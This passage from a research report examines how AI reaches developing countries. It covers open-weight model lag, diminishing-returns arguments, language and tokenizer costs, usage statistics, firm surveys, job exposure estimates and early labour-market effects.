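| Private benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 8–10 months |

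The lag on private benchmarks is probably closer to what users experience with unfamiliar work. Developers can tune a model to do well on public tests, deliberately or not, and those behind the frontier have a strong reason to do so. The age of the tests also affects the measured lag. The newsletter SemiAnalysis compared models on the benchmarks that were standard when the models came out. On those, DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024, was almost level with GPT-4o, which was then seven months old.

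Even a lag of ten months is short compared with the time most technologies take to reach poorer countries. A hospital in Dhaka can download an open-weight model today that is better than any model a hospital could buy in 2024.

### The argument from diminishing returns

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that the biggest spenders' advantage will shrink even if their spending keeps growing exponentially. It compares a leading developer with a "meek" one that spends $1,000 on training every year.

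Their measure of performance is loss, which is lower the better a model predicts the next token in a text. Loss falls as training compute C rises, but each further improvement needs a larger increase in compute:

L = 1,070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The 1.7 is the part that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. Both developers benefit from better chips, which give 1.4 times as much compute per dollar each year, and from better algorithms, which make each unit of compute 2.8 times as effective. The meek developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.92-fold a year. The leader also spends 3.57 times as much each year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold. If both start with C₀, the gap in loss after t years is

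gap = 1,070 × [(3.92ᵗ × C₀)^(−0.155) − (14ᵗ × C₀)^(−0.155)]

With $1,000 buying about 10²⁰ operations at the start, the equation gives these results:

| Years | Leader's yearly spending | Meek model's loss above 1.7 | Leader's loss above 1.7 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3 | $45,000 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 10 | $336 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

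The gap between the leader and the meek developer is widest after about 3.3 years and then narrows. By year ten, the leader spends 336,000 times as much as the meek developer but has a smaller advantage than it had in year three. By then the leader has little room left to improve, while the meek developer still gains from the chips and algorithms that everyone shares.

Most people in developing countries will use models without training them, and the argument is stronger for users. Gundlach and colleagues consider someone who can spend one cent per million tokens. Based on earlier price data, they assume that the size of model this person can afford grows ninefold a year. A model ten times larger takes about a hundred times as much compute to train, so the user catches up quickly and can eventually run the best model available.

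### Testing the assumptions

The model's assumption that compute spending grows 3.57-fold a year is realistic. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth in total compute spending close to that, at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. The growth rate hardly affects when the gap peaks, which is still after 3.3 years with fourfold growth. The timing depends much more on how fast loss falls with compute. An older estimate of that relationship, with an exponent of 0.057 instead of 0.155, delays the peak to about ten years.

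The assumption that developers share algorithmic progress is weaker, because companies now keep many of their methods secret. Gundlach and colleagues also assume that models learn from a fixed body of human text. Developers increasingly train models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, or on data generated by other models, and Gundlach and colleagues say they are uncertain whether their results apply to such training.

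Progress in leading AI has not slowed. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The training method behind reasoning models raised returns at a time when they might have been expected to diminish.

Open-weight models are not catching up steadily either. Raschka's figures show no clear trend, and Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag has risen from three months to four. These figures do not test the argument directly, because Moonshot and DeepSeek do not have fixed budgets. A fairer test would compare models at the same price over time. Gundlach and colleagues tried this with models priced between 50 cents and a dollar per million tokens, and found that their scores on a general knowledge test had moved much closer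 to the best scores. When they compared models of a fixed size instead, the gap was constant or growing, and they call the data inconclusive.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, explains why the measurements disagree. It proves that the gap must eventually close on any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of correct answers on a test. On a measure with no upper limit, the gap closes only if performance rises more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow. The length of the tasks that a model can complete has no upper limit and rises much faster than that.

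Suppose a task has many steps, and one mistake ruins it. If the chance of a mistake at each step is ε, a model has an even chance of finishing a task of about 0.69 ÷ ε steps. That is about 69 steps for a follower that errs once in 100 steps, and 693 for a leader that errs once in 1,000. On a ten-step task, the follower succeeds 90 percent of the time and the leader 99 percent. If both become ten times more reliable, those rates rise to 99.0 and 99.9 percent, a difference few users would notice. But the follower now has an even chance of finishing a task of 693 steps and the leader one of 6,931, so the gap in task length has grown tenfold.

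Whether concentration matters to a poorer country depends on what people there need from AI. Once a model can correctly translate a form or identify a common crop disease, a more capable model can't improve on the answer. Software engineering may have no such limit, because a model that can take on longer projects is always worth more. Fogelson and colleagues add that in some contests only rank matters. If a software company in Nairobi bids against one in Boston for the same contract, it can earn nothing even if it is only slightly worse.

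Mozilla's data on task length do not yet fit this theory. The length of the tasks that open-weight models can manage has doubled every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in less than a year. That would be surprising, given the difference in budgets, and the faster rate may reflect only a few strong releases from China.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues in his newsletter, Interconnects, that the price of a task collapses once an open model can do it, while the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. He says this keeps open models in "a state of perpetual catch-up". In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), he expects businesses to use open models increasingly for repetitive work. He thinks closed developers could pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users, which a company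 that only publishes weights does not receive.

### Running a model that is free to download

Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz. Even when compressed to four bits per parameter, a common practice, the model needs 1,400 gigabytes of memory. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes, so holding the weights takes at least 18 chips. Renting these nonstop for a year at $2 per chip-hour would cost about $315,000. Few of the African institutions that the Science for Africa Foundation surveyed could afford this.

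Most users can avoid the expense of chips by paying a hosting company, which spreads it over thousands of customers. Because anyone may host an open-weight model, hosts compete on price. Mozilla reports that the best open model costs 60 percent as much as the closed leader and scores only three points lower on a benchmark index. But the hosts rent or buy the same scarce chips as everyone else. Marciniak warns that a market can offer a wide choice of models that all depend on the same cloud provider or chip supplier.

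Developers who publish a model's weights may still withhold the training data and code that others would need to reproduce or study it. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes such open-weight models from open-source ones, which include the data and code as well. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the full information about its data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Some developers outside that group do provide it. A public consortium in Switzerland, for example, trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and code.

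Widder, West and Whittaker (2024), in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, argue that openness alone does little to reduce the concentration of power in AI. They accept that open models let outsiders inspect, reuse and extend them. But large companies still control the compute, the data and the main software tools for building AI, and a company that releases a model can benefit when outsiders improve it for free or build products that suit its systems. Their argument concerns power over the industry, so users can still benefit greatly from open models. For example, a clinic can save money by using a free model even if the release also strengthens the company that made it.

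### Who decides what stays open

The supply of good open models depends on a few companies. In Lambert's timeline of key open-weight releases, Meta's Llama models are prominent until July 2024 and then disappear. All four releases listed for 2026 come from two Chinese companies, Moonshot and Z.ai. A company might stop publishing weights because it needs the revenue or because its government objects. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in 2026 and decided against it, and that a major American developer resumed releasing them.

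A company cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded, so if it stopped releasing open models, users would keep the ones they have. Those models would slowly become outdated, which would matter little for classifying documents but a great deal for defending a bank's computers against attackers with newer models.

Licences can also exclude whole regions. Meta's licence for Llama 3.2, released in 2024, barred people and companies based in the European Union from using the versions that could interpret images. Closed models are easier to restrict, since the developer can refuse any request. OpenAI offered GPT-3 only to approved developers for more than a year before its full release in November 2021. Anthropic does not serve China, and in September 2025 it also barred companies more than half owned by firms from China or other unsupported countries, even if they operate elsewhere,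 such as in Singapore or Lagos.

Such restrictions may be justified when a model could help someone attack a power grid or make a weapon. But they still create a difference between countries that price data do not show, because a model has no price for customers who are not allowed to buy it. Raschka's measure also leaves out any model that only a few selected customers can use.

### The dispute over distillation

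Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, as Anthropic has accused MiniMax of doing. The developer sends the stronger model many questions, collects its answers and trains the new model to produce similar ones. Companies routinely do it with their own models to make small, fast versions. DeepSeek, for example, used R1 to train smaller models based on Qwen and Llama, and published them.

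The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission, which the large American developers forbid in their terms. OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2025 that it had seen evidence that DeepSeek had done this. DeepSeek later said it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, although web pages in its training data contained some.

Developers that pay for the original research argue that distillation lets others copy it at a fraction of the cost, which weakens the incentive to invest. Defenders call it a standard technique and point out that the leading companies trained their own models on text that other people wrote, often without asking. For users in poorer countries, it matters how much of the short lag is due to distillation. If much of it is, the leaders could lengthen the lag by blocking suspicious customers or hiding their models' reasoning. Those measures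 would make little difference if the lag is short mostly because of published research and the followers' own work. Outsiders can't determine how much distillation contributes, because the companies that know what was in the training data have an interest in the answer.

### Languages

Almost all the figures for price and lag come from tests in English. Models learn mostly from internet text, which is scarce in many widely spoken languages. Researchers call these low-resource languages.

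OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives results for a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, which the company machine-translated from English into other languages. GPT-4 answered 85.5 percent of the questions correctly in English, 78.5 percent in Swahili and 62 percent in Telugu, an Indian language with more than 80 million speakers. In late 2024, OpenAI tested its o1 model on the same exam with professional translations. It scored about 92 percent in English, 85 percent in Swahili and 75 percent in Yoruba. The newer model therefore did about as well in Swahili as GPT-4 had in English in 2023, but it gave wrong answers about three times as often in Yoruba as in English.

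Open-weight models have done worse than closed ones in African languages. *IrokoBench* (Adelani, Ojo and colleagues, 2024) tested models on reasoning, mathematics and general knowledge in more than a dozen of these languages, using human-translated questions. The best open-weight model scored about three fifths as high as GPT-4o. Open-weight models were only months behind in English at the time, so a lag measured in English can greatly understate the lag for a speaker of Wolof or Oromo. Newer models have probably narrowed the gap, but few developers report results for these languages when they release a model.

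The price of using a model also depends on the language. Companies charge by the token, a piece of text produced by a program called a tokenizer. Developers build the tokenizer from sample text, giving common strings of letters their own tokens. A common English word is usually a single token, while a word in a rare script may be cut into individual letters or even parts of letters. Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*, compared translations of the same sentences. With GPT-4's tokenizer, Portuguese and German needed about 50 percent more tokens than English, and Shan, a language of Myanmar, needed 15 times as many. A Shan speaker would therefore pay 15 times as much for the same content. The answers would also arrive more slowly, and less text would fit into a single request.

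Developers can reduce this penalty by building the tokenizer from more varied text. In *Hello GPT-4o* (2024), OpenAI compared its old and new tokenizers on a short greeting. The number of tokens fell from 145 to 33 in Gujarati and from 27 to 24 in English. The Gujarati greeting had needed 5.4 times as many tokens as the English one, and now needed 1.4 times as many. Developers may take longer to make such improvements for languages with less commercial value.

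How much the penalty matters depends on how fast prices are falling, and estimates differ. If prices fall by a factor of 13 each year, a Shan speaker pays today what an English speaker paid about 13 months ago. If they fall by 40 percent a year, the lag is more than five years.

### Small models that work offline

A model with three billion parameters needs about 1.5 gigabytes of memory at four bits per parameter, so it fits on many smartphones. Once downloaded, it works without an internet connection, and each answer costs only the electricity to charge the phone. The user's data stays on the device, and no foreign company can cut off the service or raise its price.

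Developers make small models useful by training them on far more text than models of that size once received, distilling them from larger models, and storing each parameter with less precision. They can also limit a model to one job. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis where there is no signal. Such a model only has to recognise one plant's diseases, so it doesn't need the general knowledge that makes a frontier model large.

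General models of modest size have improved as well. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models that can run on a single consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier on several common measures. Such a card costs much less than a data centre chip, but it is still a major purchase where incomes are low. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) lists open-weight releases from early 2026, including Nanbeige 4.1, with three billion parameters; Tiny Aya, from Cohere, a Canadian company that specialises in multilingual models; and a 30-billion-parameter model from the Indian company Sarvam.

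Small models have less room to store facts, so they are more likely to make things up when a question falls outside what they know. This is a particular risk offline, where the model can't look anything up and the user may have no other source to check. Small models also tend to be weakest in the languages with the least training text. People can correct this for a single language if they have the data. A Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand has built speech models from recordings that local communities provided, under a licence that leaves the communities in control of them. Te reo Māori has almost no commercial market, so large companies had little reason to build such models.

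## Usage data and job estimates: who uses AI and whose work it can do

Falling prices and open-weight models have made capable AI available to more people. Researchers use website traffic, AI companies' records and surveys of firms to estimate how many people actually use AI. To estimate whose work AI could change, they score the tasks in each job.

### Share of traffic and use per person

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, more than 70 percent of its traffic came from the United States. Within six months, middle-income countries accounted for half, according to the World Bank. In 2025, more than half of the users of ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini were in developing countries.

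Use per person is highest in rich countries. The World Bank estimates that by April 2025 nearly 25 percent of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT. The rate was only 0.7 percent in the low-income group, 4.7 percent in the lower-middle-income group and 5.8 percent in the upper-middle-income group.

Middle-income countries can account for a large share of chatbot use even when their people are less likely to use chatbots, because they have far more people. Suppose a group of rich countries has 1 billion internet users, of whom 25 percent use a chatbot, and a group of poorer countries has 5 billion, of whom 5 percent do. Each group then has 250 million chatbot users, half of the total, but an internet user in the poorer group is only a fifth as likely to be one. A company can use the share of traffic to see where its customers are. The rate per person is a better guide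 to national income, which depends on how much of a country's workforce uses AI, not on the country's size.

Low-income countries do badly on both measures. In March 2024 they accounted for less than 1 percent of visits to generative AI websites, as Daepp and Slaughter report in *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026). The 0.7 percent rate of ChatGPT use covers only internet users. If a third of a country's adults use the internet and 0.7 percent of those use ChatGPT, about one adult in 430 uses it.

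The number of visits to an AI service reflects both how many people use it and how heavily they use it. *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence* (Mahler, Wang and Weber, 2026) finds that in May 2025 ChatGPT had nearly 50 times as many visits per internet user in high-income countries as in low-income ones, 8 times as many as in lower-middle-income ones and 3 times as many as in upper-middle-income ones. Cost is one obstacle, even for people with a phone. In low-income countries, five gigabytes of mobile data costs more than 15 percent of an average person's total budget.

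The traffic figures come from Semrush, a company that estimates visits to websites. They miss most AI use in China, where other companies' chatbots dominate, so the rate for upper-middle-income countries is too low. They also count internet addresses instead of people, so someone who uses ChatGPT on a phone and an office computer may count twice. Double counting is probably more common in rich countries, which would exaggerate the gap, but it could hardly explain a 36-fold difference between the richest and poorest groups.

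### What AI companies report

*The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) compares its own estimates with recent usage figures from Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each company counts something different.

| Company | What it counts | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Use of Claude per 100,000 people of working age | 5–12 February 2026 |
| Microsoft | Percentage of working-age people who use any of 19 AI tools | January–March 2026 |
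| OpenAI | Rank of each country by ChatGPT messages per person, from a sample of consumer use | 2025 |

Microsoft's figures have the widest coverage, since they include Chinese, Russian and Korean tools, but they count a person who asks one question the same as a person who works with AI all day. Anthropic's figures reflect how much people use Claude, but they cover only that product, which Anthropic doesn't offer in China. OpenAI publishes countries' ranks but not their rates, so readers can't tell how large the gaps are. A country in 80th place could have half as many messages per person as one in 10th place, or a hundredth as many.

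On all three measures, people in richer countries generally use AI more. Mahler and colleagues report that Claude usage in the poorest countries was about a tenth of that in high-income countries. They also cite a measure covering several platforms, by which less than 10 percent of working-age people in most Sub-Saharan African countries use AI.

The gap widened in the second half of 2025, when adoption grew twice as fast in the Global North (roughly, the richer countries) as in the Global South, according to Microsoft figures that Daepp and Slaughter cite. If "twice as fast" refers to percentage points, the number of users could have grown at the same rate in both. For example, a rise from 24 to 26 percent is twice as large as a rise from 12 to 13 percent, but each increases the number of users by a twelfth.

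### What early adopters did with AI

Daepp and Slaughter studied conversations with Bing Copilot, a free Microsoft chatbot, from April to September 2024. They sampled up to 250 users per country and up to 20 conversations per user, leaving out users with fewer than five conversations. This gave them 54,841 users and 686,722 conversations from 227 countries and territories. A language model sorted each conversation into schoolwork, paid work, household tasks, personal care or leisure. Its labels were fairly close to the ones two human reviewers had agreed on, and about as close as the reviewers' own labels had been to each other.

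Schoolwork was the main purpose for most users in two thirds of the countries. It was more common in poorer countries, with a rank correlation of −0.64 between schoolwork and income per person. (A value of −1 would mean that ranking countries by schoolwork exactly reversed their ranking by income, and 0 would mean no relationship.) Paid work was also somewhat more common in poorer countries (−0.38), while leisure was more common in richer ones (0.69).

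This differs from the early internet, when less advantaged users spent relatively more of their time online on entertainment. If people in poor countries use AI mainly to study, it could raise their later earnings, though it could also do their homework for them. These figures are shares of use, so a country with very few users can have a high share of schoolwork even if few students use AI. Early adopters in a poor country are probably better educated than their neighbours, so later users may use AI for different things.

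People in Asia and Africa used English far more than expected from the number of English speakers in their countries, especially where models performed badly in the local languages. Some may have switched to English to get better answers. But English speakers may also have been more likely to try the chatbot at all, and the conversations aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations. Newer models handle many more languages well, so the pattern may have weakened since 2024.

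### Surveys of firms

For its 2026 report, the World Bank surveyed 1,355 firms in India, 777 in Nigeria, 603 in Mexico, 360 each in Kenya and Thailand, 358 in Jordan and 392 in the United States. All were formal businesses with at least five employees, in manufacturing, construction or services. The table shows the percentage that used AI, weighting the six developing countries equally.

| | Six developing countries | United States |
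|---|---|---|
| Small firms (5–19 workers): chatbots | 17 | 24 |
| Small firms: AI agents or automated processes | 8 | 14 |
| Larger firms (20 or more): chatbots | 27 | 51 |
| Larger firms: AI agents or automated processes | 14 | 42 |
| All firms: chatbots | 20 | 34 |
| All firms: AI agents or automated processes | 10 | 24 |

Among small firms, 17 percent in the developing countries use AI, compared with 24 percent in the United States. The report's overview rounds these figures to "about one-fifth" and one-fourth, which makes the gap look smaller. Larger American firms are nearly twice as likely as their counterparts in the developing countries to use chatbots, and three times as likely to use agents, which carry out a series of tasks on their own.

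Firms in the developing countries mostly use AI to look things up, write and translate, and seldom use it to change how they operate. The World Bank also scored how advanced each firm's use was. Firms scored higher if they used agents, customised their tools, or used AI for demanding tasks such as coding or in several parts of the business. On a scale where larger American firms score 100, larger firms in the developing countries scored 48 points lower.

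AI use differed widely among the six countries. Firms in Kenya and Nigeria reported using AI at rates similar to those in the United States, while rates in India, Jordan, Mexico and Thailand were lower. In Nigeria, 21 percent of firms that keep their records mainly by hand used AI in some form, usually a chatbot on a phone. A firm can therefore start using a chatbot without much other technology, although exporters and better-managed firms were more likely to use one.

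The survey leaves out most workers in poorer countries, such as market traders and people on family farms. In low- and lower-middle-income countries, nearly 90 percent of workers are in businesses with fewer than ten people, and more than half work for themselves. The American sample is also small, so its figure of 34 percent has a margin of about 5 points either way from random error alone, and the margin for small firms is wider.

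Other surveys give very different rates. *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, from the American economic research organisation NBER, reports that 69 percent of firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia use AI, based on answers from nearly 6,000 senior managers between November 2025 and January 2026. According to the World Bank's *How AI travels*, about 40 percent of firms in a group from emerging markets used AI: 9 percent only internally, 7 percent only in what they offered customers, and nearly a quarter for both. A rate can double depending on which firms answer and what they count as AI, so rates from different surveys are poor evidence of a gap between countries. The World Bank's survey is better evidence because the Bank asked firms in all seven countries the same questions.

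Mahler and colleagues report that information technology workers and teachers account for nearly three quarters of AI use at work in middle-income countries, while in high-income countries it is spread over many more occupations.

### How researchers score jobs

Exposure estimates start from the idea that a job is a bundle of tasks, some of which AI could do. Both the World Bank and Murugan and colleagues rely on scores from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work. Gmyrek and colleagues produced the scores in 2025 as follows:

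1. Take a detailed Polish list of 29,753 tasks, because the international list of occupations describes tasks only briefly.
2. Ask 1,640 workers how far AI could automate each of 2,861 representative tasks.
3. Have experts review and adjust the answers.
4. Train a model on the adjusted scores and use it to score tasks in all 436 occupations on the international list.
5. For each occupation, calculate the average score and how much the scores vary from task to task.

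The variation in scores among a job's tasks helps distinguish jobs that AI might replace from jobs it might assist. Suppose every task of a data-entry clerk scores about 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. AI could do most of the job, so the employer may need fewer clerks. A teacher might score 0.7 for preparing worksheets but 0.1 for keeping order in a classroom. AI could then save the teacher time, but the school would still need a teacher.

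Such scores measure what AI could technically do, not what employers will choose to do with it. They leave out tasks that AI may create, and they become outdated quickly. AI agents have improved a great deal since workers and experts made these judgments, so the scores probably understate what AI can do now.

The same job title can also cover different work. An accounts clerk in a low-income country may keep a paper ledger and have no computer. Mahler and colleagues therefore think that standard estimates understate the difference in exposure between rich and poor countries.

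### Why the World Bank's figures differ

The World Bank estimates that generative AI could automate 4.5 percent of existing jobs in developing countries and 14.2 percent in high-income ones. It could assist workers in another 16.2 percent of jobs in developing countries. In its press release, the World Bank (2026) gives the corresponding figure for high-income countries as 18.7 percent.

| Percentage of jobs | Developing countries | High-income countries |
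|---|---|---|
| Open to automation | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| Open to assistance | 16.2 | 18.7 |
| Total | 20.7 | 32.9 |

Indermit Gill, the Bank's chief economist, writes in the foreword to the same report that AI could automate less than a tenth of jobs in developing countries and more than a third in high-income ones. The figure of 4.5 percent fits the first share, but 14.2 percent is well below the second.

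The most likely explanation is a mix-up between automation and total exposure. Automation and assistance together add up to 32.9 percent in high-income countries, or about a third, so the foreword may be comparing that total with automation alone in developing countries. Alternatively, the foreword may use an earlier estimate with a different cut-off. The report's main text and the press release both give 4.5 and 14.2 percent, so those figures are safer to use.

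The share of jobs counted as exposed to AI depends on the cut-off. The World Bank counts roughly the most exposed quarter of occupations, while other researchers count the more exposed half and therefore report much higher shares. The ILO scores give results similar to theirs when the same half is counted.

### *The Jagged Global Economy*

Murugan and colleagues avoid a cut-off by averaging the scores of all workers in a country:

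national exposure = Σ(workers in each occupation × exposure of that occupation) ÷ all workers

Exposure to AI has been calculated for 141 countries, using 40 broad groups of occupations. Luxembourg has the highest exposure, at 0.37, because so many of its people work in finance. Burundi has the lowest, at 0.14. Office and professional work accounts for 61 percent of jobs in the United States, 14 percent in India and 5 percent in Mozambique, and this share alone predicts most of the variation in exposure between countries.

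The most exposed country therefore has only 2.6 times the exposure of the least exposed, while the World Bank's share of automatable jobs is 3.2 times as high in high-income countries as in the whole group of developing ones. This is largely a result of the averaging. Imagine two countries with only farmers, who score 0.1, and clerks, who score 0.6:

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Farmers | 95% | 80% |
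| Clerks | 5% | 20% |
| Share of jobs above a cut-off of 0.5 | 5% | 20% |
| Average exposure | 0.125 | 0.20 |

Country B has four times as many jobs above the cut-off but only 1.6 times the average exposure, because the farmers' low scores still count toward the average. In Burundi, subsistence farmers, fishers and gatherers account for 69 percent of total exposure, although few people expect a chatbot to replace them. A cut-off is therefore better for judging how many jobs are at risk, though an average has the advantage of not depending on where the cut-off is set.

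The average also doesn't separate automation from assistance, and it assumes that an occupation has the same exposure everywhere. The study behind the World Bank's figures adjusts for some differences between countries. Both estimates start from the same ILO scores, so their agreement that richer countries have more exposure is not independent confirmation. Murugan and colleagues have no estimate for China because it lacks the detailed employment data they needed.

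Women are more exposed than men in 126 of the 138 countries with separate figures, mainly because more of them do office and sales work. In the Philippines, the exposure scores are 0.30 for women and 0.22 for men. India is an exception, at 0.20 for women and 0.22 for men, because so many women there work in farming.

Countries with higher exposure use AI much more. Countries whose exposure is 0.10 higher have about 12 times as much Claude use per person and, on Microsoft's measure, 20 more AI users per 100 people of working age. But once Murugan and colleagues accounted for income and the share of office jobs, exposure barely improved the prediction of AI use. Countries with many office workers also tend to have better internet connections, more computers and more education, any of which could explain the higher use.

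The World Bank likewise finds that exposure accounts for only part of the gap. An internet user in a high-income country is 36 times as likely to use ChatGPT as one in a low-income country, but exposure is only about 3 times as high.

### Job postings in South Asia and elsewhere

Call centres, data processing and other outsourced office work employ about 1.3 million people in the Philippines, and similar services have helped India's economy grow. Much of this work is highly exposed to AI. Companies in rich countries could use AI to do it domestically, or AI could make overseas workers more productive and so more attractive to hire.

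Researchers often look for early effects in online job postings. They compare occupations that AI could largely do with occupations that it could not, before and after the launch of ChatGPT:

estimated effect = change in exposed occupations − change in less exposed occupations

If postings fell by 30 percent in exposed occupations and 10 percent in other occupations, the estimated effect would be a fall of 20 percentage points. Subtracting the smaller fall removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally, such as a recession.

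Postings can fall sharply in a few occupations while the effect on hiring as a whole is slight. In South Asia, monthly job postings fell by about 20 percent in the white-collar occupations that AI could most easily replace, according to the World Bank. In a broader estimate from 196,202 firms, postings were only 1.6 percent lower when exposure to AI was three-quarters of the way up the range than when it was one-quarter of the way up.

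The slowdown was greater at South Asian branches of foreign multinationals than at local firms. Multinationals may find it easier to move automated work back to another country, or they may have adopted AI sooner. In India and China, entry-level jobs were affected most, so graduates looking for a first job may be harmed more than people who already have one.

Huang and colleagues, whom the World Bank cites, examined online job postings in 84 economies from 2021 to 2025. They found a clear fall in high-income countries and a much smaller, statistically insignificant one elsewhere. This doesn't rule out an effect of AI in developing countries, because online postings cover only a small and unusual part of the labour market there, and an average over many countries could hide losses in India or the Philippines.

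The method works only if more and less exposed occupations would have followed the same trend without AI, which is doubtful for these years. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Both hit software jobs, which are also highly exposed to AI. The finding that losses vary with exposure even among white-collar jobs is some evidence that AI contributed, but it doesn't rule out these other causes.

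Postings are also an imperfect measure of employment, because an employer that stops hiring may keep all its existing staff, and some firms recruit through contacts without advertising. AI also creates some vacancies, but few of them are in developing countries. In the first half of 2025, the share of postings that mentioned AI skills was more than five times as high in high-income countries as in middle-income ones.

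### Freelance contracts

AI's effects appear sooner on freelance platforms, because clients can stop buying a service from one week to the next. Seven months after ChatGPT's release, weekly demand for freelancers in jobs that AI could easily automate had fallen by 21 percent relative to more manual work, according to Imperial College London. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) also found that freelancers in the most affected occupations on one large platform lost work and earnings. They found similar effects after the release of AI image generators. This strengthens the case that AI was the cause, because an unrelated slump would be unlikely to hit writers and then designers just after the release of tools that do their work.

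The World Bank reports that jobs outsourced to developing countries on a major freelance platform fell by 39 percent in 2025, especially in occupations that AI can easily replace. Its source is a conference presentation, *Automation without Borders* (Betai and Chen 2026). The larger fall in those occupations suggests that AI contributed, but the 39 percent also includes any fall caused by weaker demand, new trade barriers or clients moving to another platform. To isolate AI's contribution, researchers would need to subtract the change in similar outsourced jobs that AI cannot do.

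The figure also covers only one platform. A company that buys a logo from a freelancer in Manila can switch to an image generator at once, but a bank with a call centre there may be held back by a contract lasting several years, rules on customer data and customers who want to speak to a person. What happens to freelance work could therefore happen later to call centres, or freelance work could be more vulnerable.

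AI can help some workers compete even in a shrinking market. *Levelling the playing field*, from the National University of Singapore, compares native and non-native English speakers who work as freelancers. After ChatGPT's release, non-native speakers lost 1.5 percent fewer jobs and improved their total earnings by 5.5 percent relative to native speakers. They also won larger contracts, probably because clients could no longer tell as easily whose English was weak.

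The comparison can't show whether non-native speakers gained overall, because ChatGPT affected native speakers too. If native speakers' earnings fell by 10 percent, a relative improvement of 5.5 percent would still leave non-native speakers about 5 percent worse off. India and the Philippines may benefit less than other countries, since good English is one reason foreign companies hire there. A freelancer in Vietnam who uses ChatGPT to write fluent English could take work from one in the Philippines.

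### Studies that find no effect or a rise

Some research finds no loss of outsourced work. The World Bank cites Bastos and Nayyar (2026), who found no measurable effect of AI in American data on trade in services. It also cites Stapleton and O'Kane (2021), who found that AI increased outsourcing to developing countries by making firms more productive. A more productive firm can grow and buy more services abroad, even if it needs fewer of them for each sale.

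These findings don't necessarily contradict the fall on freelance platforms. Stapleton and O'Kane published their study before ChatGPT existed, when AI could do much less of the work that overseas staff do. Trade statistics record how much companies pay for services, so they can hold steady while fewer people do the work. They also combine many kinds of service, so a rise in engineering or software exports could offset a fall in transcription.

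The evidence is strongest for a loss of freelance writing and similar tasks, fairly good for fewer entry-level postings in occupations exposed to AI, and much weaker for outsourcing as a whole. Researchers could test the effect on outsourcing better by tracking employment and pay at Indian and Philippine outsourcing companies over several years, and comparing clients that adopted AI early with similar clients that adopted it late.

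### Low exposure as protection and as a limit

A country where most people farm or sell goods in a market has few office jobs for AI to replace, but it also has less work that AI can speed up. Suppose all workers produced the same amount, and AI then raised the output of every exposed worker by 20 percent. On the World Bank's estimates of total exposure, output would rise by 6.6 percent in high-income countries and 4.1 percent in developing ones. *AI and the Global Productivity Divide* (2025), a paper from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, also predicts that poorer countries will benefit less, because they have few of the knowledge-intensive services where most gains occur.

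The balance between risk and benefit is better in developing countries, however. They have 3.6 jobs that AI could assist for every job it could automate, compared with 1.3 in high-income countries. Whether workers benefit depends on their access to computers and the internet. Clerks whose jobs AI could automate usually work at a computer already, while nurses and teachers whom AI could help may have no reliable connection, so the losses could come before the gains.

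A small share of jobs can also account for much of a country's growth. In Kenya, finance, information technology and professional services provided 2 percent of jobs but 19 percent of economic growth between 2006 and 2019, according to the World Bank. Egypt, Jordan and Morocco have built service exports in a region where youth unemployment exceeds 25 percent in some countries. If AI shrinks these industries or stops them from growing, many graduates may never find the jobs they trained for, even though few current workers will lose theirs.

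Low exposure at home offers less protection to a country that depends on income from abroad. Tajikistan's exposure is 0.22, well below average, but remittances equaled 48 percent of its GDP in 2024, and most come from Russia, where exposure is 0.30. When Murugan and colleagues adjust for the source of remittances, Tajikistan's score also rises to 0.30. However, they use the average exposure of all jobs in Russia, which overstates the exposure of a Tajik migrant on a Moscow building site, whose work AI cannot yet do.

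## Field experiments: what AI tools have achieved in developing countries

Data on who uses AI do not show whether AI makes its users better off. In the World Bank's survey, exporters and better-managed firms were more likely to use chatbots, and such firms would probably earn more than others even without AI. Anyone who simply compared the profits of users and non-users would mistake some of the effect of good management for an effect of AI.

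Researchers can avoid this mistake with a randomized trial, in which chance decides who gets the tool. If the groups are large enough, they start out alike in management, education and everything else, including things that nobody measured. Any later difference that is too large to be luck is an effect of the tool:

effect = average result of people offered the tool − average result of people not offered it

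The comparison includes everyone who was offered the tool, even those who never opened it, because people who choose to use it may be more motivated or more able than those who don't.

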